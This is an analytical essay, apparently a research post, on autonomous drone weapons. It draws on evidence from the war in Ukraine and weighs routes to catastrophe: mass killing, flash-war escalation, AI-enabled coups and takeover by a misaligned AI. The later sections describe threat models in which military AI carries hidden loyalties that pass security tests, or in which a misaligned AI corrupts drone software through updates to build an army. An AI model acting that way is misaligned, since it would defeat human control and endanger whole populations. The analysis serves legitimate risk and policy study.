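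*Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reported that Germany had financed 50,000 drones from the company that made the $400 drone. Hitting the helicopter was a lucky shot and is little guide to how the average drone performs, but the CSIS success rates allow a rough estimate of the cost per hit. A $400 drone that succeeds one time in seven costs $2,800 per hit. If a $300 computer raises the rate to three in four, the cost falls to about $930.

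CSIS's figure of 70 to 80% counts drones that reached a target soldiers had already found, and CSIS warns that they often land within a "reasonable radius" of it rather than on an exact point. Aguirre assumes that half of all drones would kill someone, but his drones would have to find a person and then kill them, so the higher CSIS figure doesn't show that his assumption is modest. The Ukrainian figures do show that software can fly a cheap drone to its target through jamming, which is an important part of his scenario but probably not the hardest.

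### Russia's V2U

The Russian V2U, a small aircraft with a three-kilogram warhead, is the best-documented drone that may choose its own targets. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes a statement from Ukraine's military intelligence service that the drone's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets using AI. Serhii Flash, a Ukrainian specialist who posts about drones on Telegram, gave its range as 80 to 100 kilometres and counted 30 to 50 flights a day in May 2025. He suspected that the Russians were still training the software.

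Ukrainian sources disagree about whether the V2U has an operator. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, partly because Ukrainian technicians found no parts for remote control in the V2Us they examined. Ukrainian intelligence had earlier said that a pilot could fly the V2U over the mobile-phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. The Russians may have built more than one version, or removed the link later. The drone's ability to select targets does not prove that it did so in any particular attack.

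There is less evidence about another Russian drone, the Shahed MS001. A Ukrainian official called it a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

### Reported strikes without an operator

The earliest claimed case of an autonomous drone attack comes from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down" retreating fighters there in 2020. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, and the manufacturer denied that the drone attacks without an operator's command.

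The first claimed deaths from such a strike in Ukraine date from 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to an area near Bakhmut in a "Terminator" mode, with no link to a pilot and orders to attack everything they found. He said piloted drones sent afterwards found a truck that had been hit and two dead Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls this the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing on its own decision, "if true". That caution is sensible, because UNITED24 Media notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence and his company sells drones.

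The evidence is much stronger for the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia of 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians near a petrol station: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that the drone was one of a group of about six Molniyas, a cheap Russian model. None had an antenna or transmitted a signal. The onboard computers were unencrypted, so experts could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the targets the drones were trained to attack. They concluded that an operator sent each drone towards a place such as the petrol station, and that the software then picked the exact object to hit.

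*Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that an AI-guided Russian drone searching for propane tanks hit a wall and exploded before it reached them. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls the strike the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians but accepts that the civilians were not the target. Moffett, who has written a book on military algorithms, still thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target is likely a war crime.

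| Place and date | What the software was looking for | Reported deaths | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Retreating fighters and vehicles | None confirmed | UN panel of experts |
| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Anything in the chosen area | Two soldiers | The drones' maker |
| Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | Unclear; V2Us dived at cars and people in a market | Unclear | Serhii Flash |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Propane tanks | Three civilians | Ukrainian officials and investigators |

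Bakhmut is the only case in which someone with direct knowledge says the software was allowed to attack people, and it is also the case with the weakest evidence. Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, but as of August 2026 nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

### Swarms and salvos

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), like Kallenborn, reserves the word "swarm" for drones that coordinate as a group, though news reports often use it for any large drone attack. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has managed such coordination at scale. Russia sends hundreds of long-range Shahed drones at once, mixed with decoys, but each mostly follows a route that planners set in advance. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 was not a swarm either. It took eighteen months of human planning, and its 117 FPV drones hit Russian bomber bases from hiding places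 inside Russia.

Ukraine has come closer with Styx, software from the company Swarmer. An operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide scouting and attack among themselves and adjust when one goes down. Veselov writes of groups of "three, eight, or even twenty-five", but does not make clear whether the twenty-five flew in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units usually flew three together and had flown up to eight, so eight is the safest figure for the largest coordinated group in battle. Flash saw seven Russian V2Us circle over Velykyi Burluk before they dived. He thought coloured markings on the wings let the drones recognise one another, which would allow some coordination without radio signals that could be jammed.

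Salvos are about a hundred times larger. Ukraine launched almost 800 drones in one attack in August 2026, according to *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026). *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* also mentions a reported plan, not yet carried out, to send about 1,000 AI-guided drones a night against Moscow's airports. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in May, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026).

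The lack of large swarms counts against Kallenborn's scenario more than Russell's, which does not depend on coordination. Shaheds already fly without a pilot at the controls, so Russia's salvos are a fair but crude test of how deadly large numbers of drones can be without coordination. In 2025 Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones, by Ukraine's count, and UN monitors attributed about 700 civilian deaths to long-range weapons, including missiles. That is more than 70 drones for each death, while Aguirre assumed two. Russia aimed many of the drones at power stations and factories, and many were decoys, so a campaign against people would surely kill more per drone, but it would have to kill over thirty times more to match Aguirre's estimate.

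### Kherson

In Kherson, the Ukrainian city where drones most resemble those in the films, human pilots fly them. Russian units across the river have used cheap FPV drones and grenade-dropping quadcopters to chase pedestrians, cyclists, cars and ambulances. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 civilians in under a year and amounted to crimes against humanity. By October it had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the front and put the toll at over 200 dead and 2,000 injured. The pilots could see whom they were attacking, and their units posted videos of the attacks online.

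These findings weaken the idea that keeping a person in control protects civilians, since the pilots in Kherson used their control to hunt civilians. They also give some support to Russell's claim that a swarm could dominate a city while killing few of its people. Thousands fled, and the commission concluded that the attacks were partly meant to drive them out. But the attacks took many pilots many months. If software could do the same job, a commander could attack far more towns without needing hundreds of soldiers willing to take part.

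### How well the defences work

Jamming probably stopped more small drones than any other defence in the first years of the war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, from all causes, including jamming. Autonomy and fibre-optic cable are making jamming less effective. Both armies also hang nets over supply roads and issue shotguns to soldiers, but there are few reliable figures on how many drones these stop.

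Ukraine increasingly counters long-range drones with interceptors, which are small, cheap drones that chase the attacker and ram it or explode beside it. Harasym and colleagues, citing Ukrainian sources, report that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. UNITED24 Media credits them with nearly 30% of aerial kills and a success rate of up to 95% with AI assistance. The 95% figure is a best case from an outlet close to the government, and it describes single interceptions, not the share of an attack that Ukraine stops.

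Russia responded with jet-powered drones that most interceptors could not catch. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down fell. By late September Ukraine's kill rate against the jets had reached 55%, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. At that rate an attacker needs about 2.2 times as many drones to do the same damage as if none were shot down, which makes an attack more expensive but not prohibitively so. The higher price of each drone may add more to the cost. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) observes that the jets have lost the main advantage of the older models, their low price, and that defending against them will be expensive too. We can infer little from this about palm-sized drones at street level, which interceptors would struggle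 to find among buildings.

### How the films compare with the war

*Slaughterbots* was close to right about price and mass production. It was partly right about defence, since Ukraine stops a large share of massed drones but has no lasting defence against them. The weapons are still quite different from those in the film. The drones that may have attacked without an operator carry kilograms of explosive and search for vehicles or fuel tanks rather than faces.

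So far, the armed groups known to use drones, including Mexican cartels and jihadists in the Sahel, have used piloted ones. But the parts for autonomy are easy to get. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the Jetson Orin to students, developers and startups and not to Russia, but Russian engineers obtained it anyway. CSIS found that volunteers working at "garage" level developed the Molniya before the state financed mass production. A competent armed group could plausibly do the same and build dozens of drones, though the factories that build thousands belong to states.

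Tegmark's statement in November 2026 that slaughterbots were "killing innocent civilians" is true only in a narrow sense. An autonomous weapon very probably did kill three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, but the word "slaughterbots" suggests drones that target people, and this one was targeting gas tanks and missed. One documented attack is also weak evidence that such killings are ongoing. The UN and the ICRC were more careful that August, when they warned that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans. In places such as Kherson, pilots do use drones to hunt Ukrainian civilians on a large scale, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover those attacks because humans control the drones.

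### Ukraine's case for autonomy

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and cannot sustain losses at the same rate. Supporters of its AI programme argue that a country in that position should not have to give up a technology that lets one operator do the work of several, especially when Russia is already using it. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also called the promise of a human in the loop "nonsensical", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine.

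Campaigners can answer that the treaty they want would let Ukraine keep most of the autonomous systems it uses. Interceptors attack other machines, and terminal guidance takes over only after a human has chosen the target, so both would stay legal. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that many more people could die without new rules, because existing law governs human decisions and does not fit weapons that adapt by themselves. McAuliffe fears that battlefield incentives will displace human judgement about proportionate force and civilian harm. Autonomy also does not clearly favour the weaker side, since Russia can copy the software and put it in more drones.

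The answer works better for interceptors than for the front line. Calibre Defence notes that armies now keep most of their armoured vehicles well back, so the targets a small drone can reach are increasingly soldiers on foot or in civilian cars. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid the use of autonomous drones that Ukraine's commanders may soon want most.

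## Whether autonomous weapons add a separate route to catastrophe or takeover

Autonomous weapons could contribute to a global catastrophe by killing enormous numbers of people directly, making a war between great powers more likely, letting a few people seize power without needing soldiers, or giving a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve) an army to take over. How much each of these adds to the risks people already worry about depends on whether the danger would exist without autonomous weapons, and on whether it requires AI far more capable than the software in today's drones.

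| Route | Would the danger exist without autonomous weapons? | Does it need much more advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing by drones | No | No |
| Escalation to nuclear war | Yes, but they may increase it | No |
| Seizure of power by a few people | Yes, but they remove an obstacle | Probably, to keep power |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Yes | Yes |

### Mass killing by drones alone

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Turchin estimated what it would take for drones to kill everyone. He started with a deliberately crude model that assumed a world of ten billion people, one death per drone, and a price of $30 for a small drone with a camera. The drones alone would cost $300 billion, even if none missed and delivery were free. Turchin thought no superpower would spend more than about $100 billion on such a weapon, and concluded that the price per drone would have to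 fall below $10 and perhaps below $1.

He then turned the usual objections into further conditions. The drones would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, probably with large drones carrying small ones, and they would have to get through any defences. Superintelligence would have to arrive at least several years after good robot brains, or it would overtake drones as a danger. Finally, somebody would need a reason, such as an arms race or a world war, to build such an army and turn it on civilians, unless a hacker or a mistaken command set it off.

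Turchin put the chance of extinction by this route at about 1%, though he did not derive the figure. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, and germs would reach remote populations, while drones would hunt people who were scattered or lightly protected. People who could survive one of these weapons might not survive all three.

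The conditions for extinction are still far from met. Turchin thought factories might be able to make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, but the largest producers make millions a year. A small armed drone costs roughly $500 today, so one for each of the world's eight billion people would cost $4 trillion, more than all the world's armed forces spend in a year.

A global catastrophe short of extinction would take far fewer drones. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold at one million deaths across several world regions within a few years. They doubted that autonomous weapons could cause that many deaths soon, partly because a 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only 2,000 over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete.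 If one drone in twenty killed somebody, a million deaths would take 20 million drones and cost about $20 billion, including delivery, which a great power could afford.

Maas and colleagues argue more convincingly that states able to build such a force already have other weapons at least as destructive. Turchin estimated that biological weapons might cost thousands of times less. Drones would therefore add little to what a nuclear power can already do. They would add more for a middling state without nuclear weapons, or for a government that wanted to kill one ethnic group and spare its neighbours. Maas and colleagues list genocide among the uses that researchers have neglected.

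None of this requires advanced AI. Turchin's version of the program has three instructions: find a human, kill the human, repeat.

### Escalation between great powers

Paul Scharre, who dismissed *Slaughterbots*, takes the danger of accidental war much more seriously. He calls it a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and American share prices fell by about 9% within minutes before mostly recovering. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre argues that nobody can impose a similar halt on two armies whose machines have started shooting at each other. Aguirre quotes Scharre's doctoral dissertation in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. The dissertation concluded that the widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability.

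Aguirre adds a reason to think better engineering won't solve the problem. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. When autonomous weapons fight each other, designers therefore have a motive to make them faster and less predictable, until neither side's officers can foresee what the weapons will do or intervene in time.

There is little evidence on how often the speed of autonomous weapons would cause unintended escalation. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published the results of a war game in which players commanded partly autonomous forces in a crisis in East Asia, and the machines' speed did lead to such escalation. But this was a single game, and the players faced no real stakes.

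War could also become more likely because leaders find it easier to start. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons harm no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even so, they argue, a government that no longer risks its own soldiers will face less opposition at home. Countries of similar strength would have more small clashes, any of which might escalate. Invading a weaker country would become easier, and the victims, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism. These risks would grow as the weapons improved.

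The sceptical commenter under Aguirre's post replied that states go to war over national interests, and that they have not historically become much more willing to fight as their weapons became more precise. Aguirre pointed to America's drone strikes as evidence that lower risk does encourage violence. But humans piloted those drones, so if the effect is real, it comes from keeping soldiers out of danger and does not depend on autonomy.

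Aguirre also set the lives that autonomous weapons might save against the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that machines would spare W soldiers who would otherwise die in a conventional war, but would raise the chance of a nuclear war by d. If the nuclear war would kill N people, the expected cost is d × N lives, so the machines save lives overall only if

d < W / N.

Aguirre puts W at tens of thousands at most and N at between one and seven billion. If W is 50,000 and N is one billion, a d of 0.00005, or a one-in-20,000 increase in the chance of nuclear war, would cancel out the benefit. If N is seven billion deaths, an increase of one in 140,000 would be enough.

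The commenter thought this undercounted the lives saved. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. That raises the threshold to 0.065 percentage points, still well below the estimates of nuclear risk that Aguirre cites, which range from 0.5% to 20% over the next few decades. The commenter conceded that the nuclear risk mattered much more than the direct effects.

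But the same arithmetic can favour autonomous weapons. If they lowered the chance of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points, they would save 50,000 lives in expectation, in addition to the soldiers. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether d is positive or negative, and nobody can measure a change that small. The commenter's plausible reason why it might be negative is that a clash is less likely to escalate if few people die at the start. In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

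But Trump had hours to decide, and a flash war would not allow that much time. Whether autonomous weapons make escalation more likely probably depends more on whether a person must approve each increase in force than on how many people die in the first clash. The treaty that campaigners want would only partly help. It would ban weapons that target people, but a flash war between great powers would mostly involve machines attacking ships, aircraft, missiles and other machines. Weapons used this way would fall under the treaty's looser rules on supervision.

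Several researchers think this debate concentrates on the wrong machines. Maas and colleagues judge that AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons has "significantly higher" potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons do. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls AI in nuclear command and control the most serious long-term risk from military AI. Software might mistake something harmless for a missile launch, or track submarines so well that the country that owns them fears losing them in a first strike. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a human who acts on a false warning can still start a war. Ruhl (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, complains that the pursuit of a formal ban leaves such strategic threats aside.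 The complaint is fair, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a warning system that doesn't fire weapons.

### Seizing power without soldiers

A leader who orders troops to fire on their own people can't be sure they will obey. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 a Chinese general would not lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, so the army replaced him and other officers carried out the order. But because soldiers might refuse, anyone planning a coup must first win over many people, and armed machines could remove that need.

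Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, developed this argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** People at an AI company build a hidden allegiance into their systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
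- **Exclusive access.** A small group keeps to itself an AI that far surpasses humans at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

Armed robots matter most for the first two. A group whose AI could hack and persuade well enough might not need them.

The drones now flying in Ukraine would be of limited use to such a group. They could terrorise a crowd, but they cannot guard buildings, arrest opponents or keep the electricity on, all of which are needed to hold a capital. Replacing the people who do those jobs would take much more capable AI and robots. Repression is a nearer danger than a coup, because a government already in power has police and officials and may need machines only for orders they would refuse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that, without strong safeguards, autonomous weapons that can replace ground troops threaten representative government. Another commenter under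 Aguirre's post thought the most troubling result might be dictatorships that no longer needed popular support to survive.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would help here, because an army that had never bought them could not turn them on its own citizens. But the CCW applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless negotiators widened that scope, a new CCW protocol might leave a government free to use the weapons against demonstrators.

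Aguirre pointed out that a weapon that cannot disobey its commander removes a human check on atrocities, but one built to refuse illegal orders may also disobey when it shouldn't.

The United States has argued in court over a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had never allowed the Pentagon to use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of the models. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon threatened to end the company's contract, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reported the company's statement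 that new contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

The Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic in March under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

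Amodei's statement did not mention coups. He mainly objected that current AI is too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, and said the weapons "may prove critical" for national defence once AI improves. He raised the threat to democracy in connection with surveillance. But he wrote that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment that professional soldiers show every day; that judgment includes knowing when to refuse an order.

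The appeals court saw the company's limits as a danger in themselves. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Someone worried about coups might want models to be able to stop. Yet a private company that can stop an army's machines also has power over the army, and Forethought fears that the people who build AI, among others, might install secret loyalties in it. A developer's limits are therefore a weak substitute for legal limits, which would bind both the company and the government.

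### A misaligned AI with an army

Russell has said that a Skynet-style takeover was never his concern about autonomous weapons, but other researchers have described AI takeovers that involve armed machines. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, governments let AI systems build up robot factories and armed forces, and the AI then kills nearly everyone with engineered germs and uses drones to kill the survivors.

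The scenario illustrates the main objection to treating autonomous weapons as a cause of AI takeover, which is that an AI capable of defeating humanity would have other means. For example, Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe military cyber agents that could copy themselves across computer networks and hide in many places at once, which makes them harder to contain than any physical weapon. An AI might also get people to work for it by paying or deceiving them. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a self-improving AI would develop military abilities by itself. If they are right, a ban on autonomous weapons would not keep it unarmed for long.

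Existing drones would also make a poor army for an AI. People have to charge, repair and load them, and most fly for less than an hour. The Russian drones found without a radio link would be especially hard to take over, because nobody can send them new orders after launch. An AI would have to corrupt their software before launch, perhaps through a routine update.

Turchin argues that armed machines matter most to an AI that is not yet very powerful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that invents its own weapons, for instance by working out how to design proteins. A weaker AI might not have time for this and would use whatever armed robots already existed. This seems right, since large robotic forces would lower the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous. A takeover could then come earlier, from a system that could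 not have managed it without them. But how much this adds to the risk depends on how long AI stays at that intermediate level, which could be brief if it improves quickly.

A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check. If so, people who worry mainly about misaligned AI have a reason to care about who commands a robot army, even if they think a superintelligence could take over without one.

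### A treaty as practice for governing AI

FLI's other argument would hold even if drones never killed on a large scale. Aguirre argues that an agreement on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Autonomous weapons and AGI both give rivals a reason to race and neglect safety for fear of coming second, and both involve secrecy, armed forces and systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. International bodies that deal with AI, such as the OECD, usually leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they give diplomats no practice at the hardest part. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to succeed, because the public and most AI researchers opposed them and few companies profited from them.

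Some people concerned with AI safety regard autonomous weapons as a distraction from superintelligence. The dispute is partly about how campaigners should use their time and political goodwill. If governments will accept only so many restrictions on AI, a treaty on drones could leave less room for others, but it could also make later agreements easier. Cold War arms control gives weak support to the more hopeful view. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came before broader agreements on nuclear weapons, but better relations between the superpowers may explain all of those treaties.

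It is also doubtful that a drone treaty would teach the right lessons. Private companies build the most capable AI and sell it mainly to civilians, so rules about what armies may deploy would not cover most of the work. The sceptical commenter asked whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone anything useful about AGI. Aguirre preferred to compare autonomous weapons with biological ones, which a 1972 convention bans. Most countries did give up biological weapons, but the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining it.

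Another commenter noted that rivals can all know they would be better off cooperating and still fail to do so, and Aguirre agreed. The rivals lack a way to trust each other, which for an arms treaty usually means inspection. Drones may be harder to inspect than the most advanced AI, since even Russell thinks inspecting their software is hopeless, whereas training the most advanced AI takes large data centres that are difficult to hide.

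This has not been the easy success that Aguirre claimed it would be. The sceptic predicted in 2020 that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle, and after the invasion of Ukraine the Geneva conference could not even promise a binding treaty. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AGI, which would have far greater military value. But Russia did the most to block the talks, and it is not a leading AI developer. An agreement on AGI would depend mainly on the United States and China, and could be negotiated outside a forum where any of more than a hundred states has a veto.
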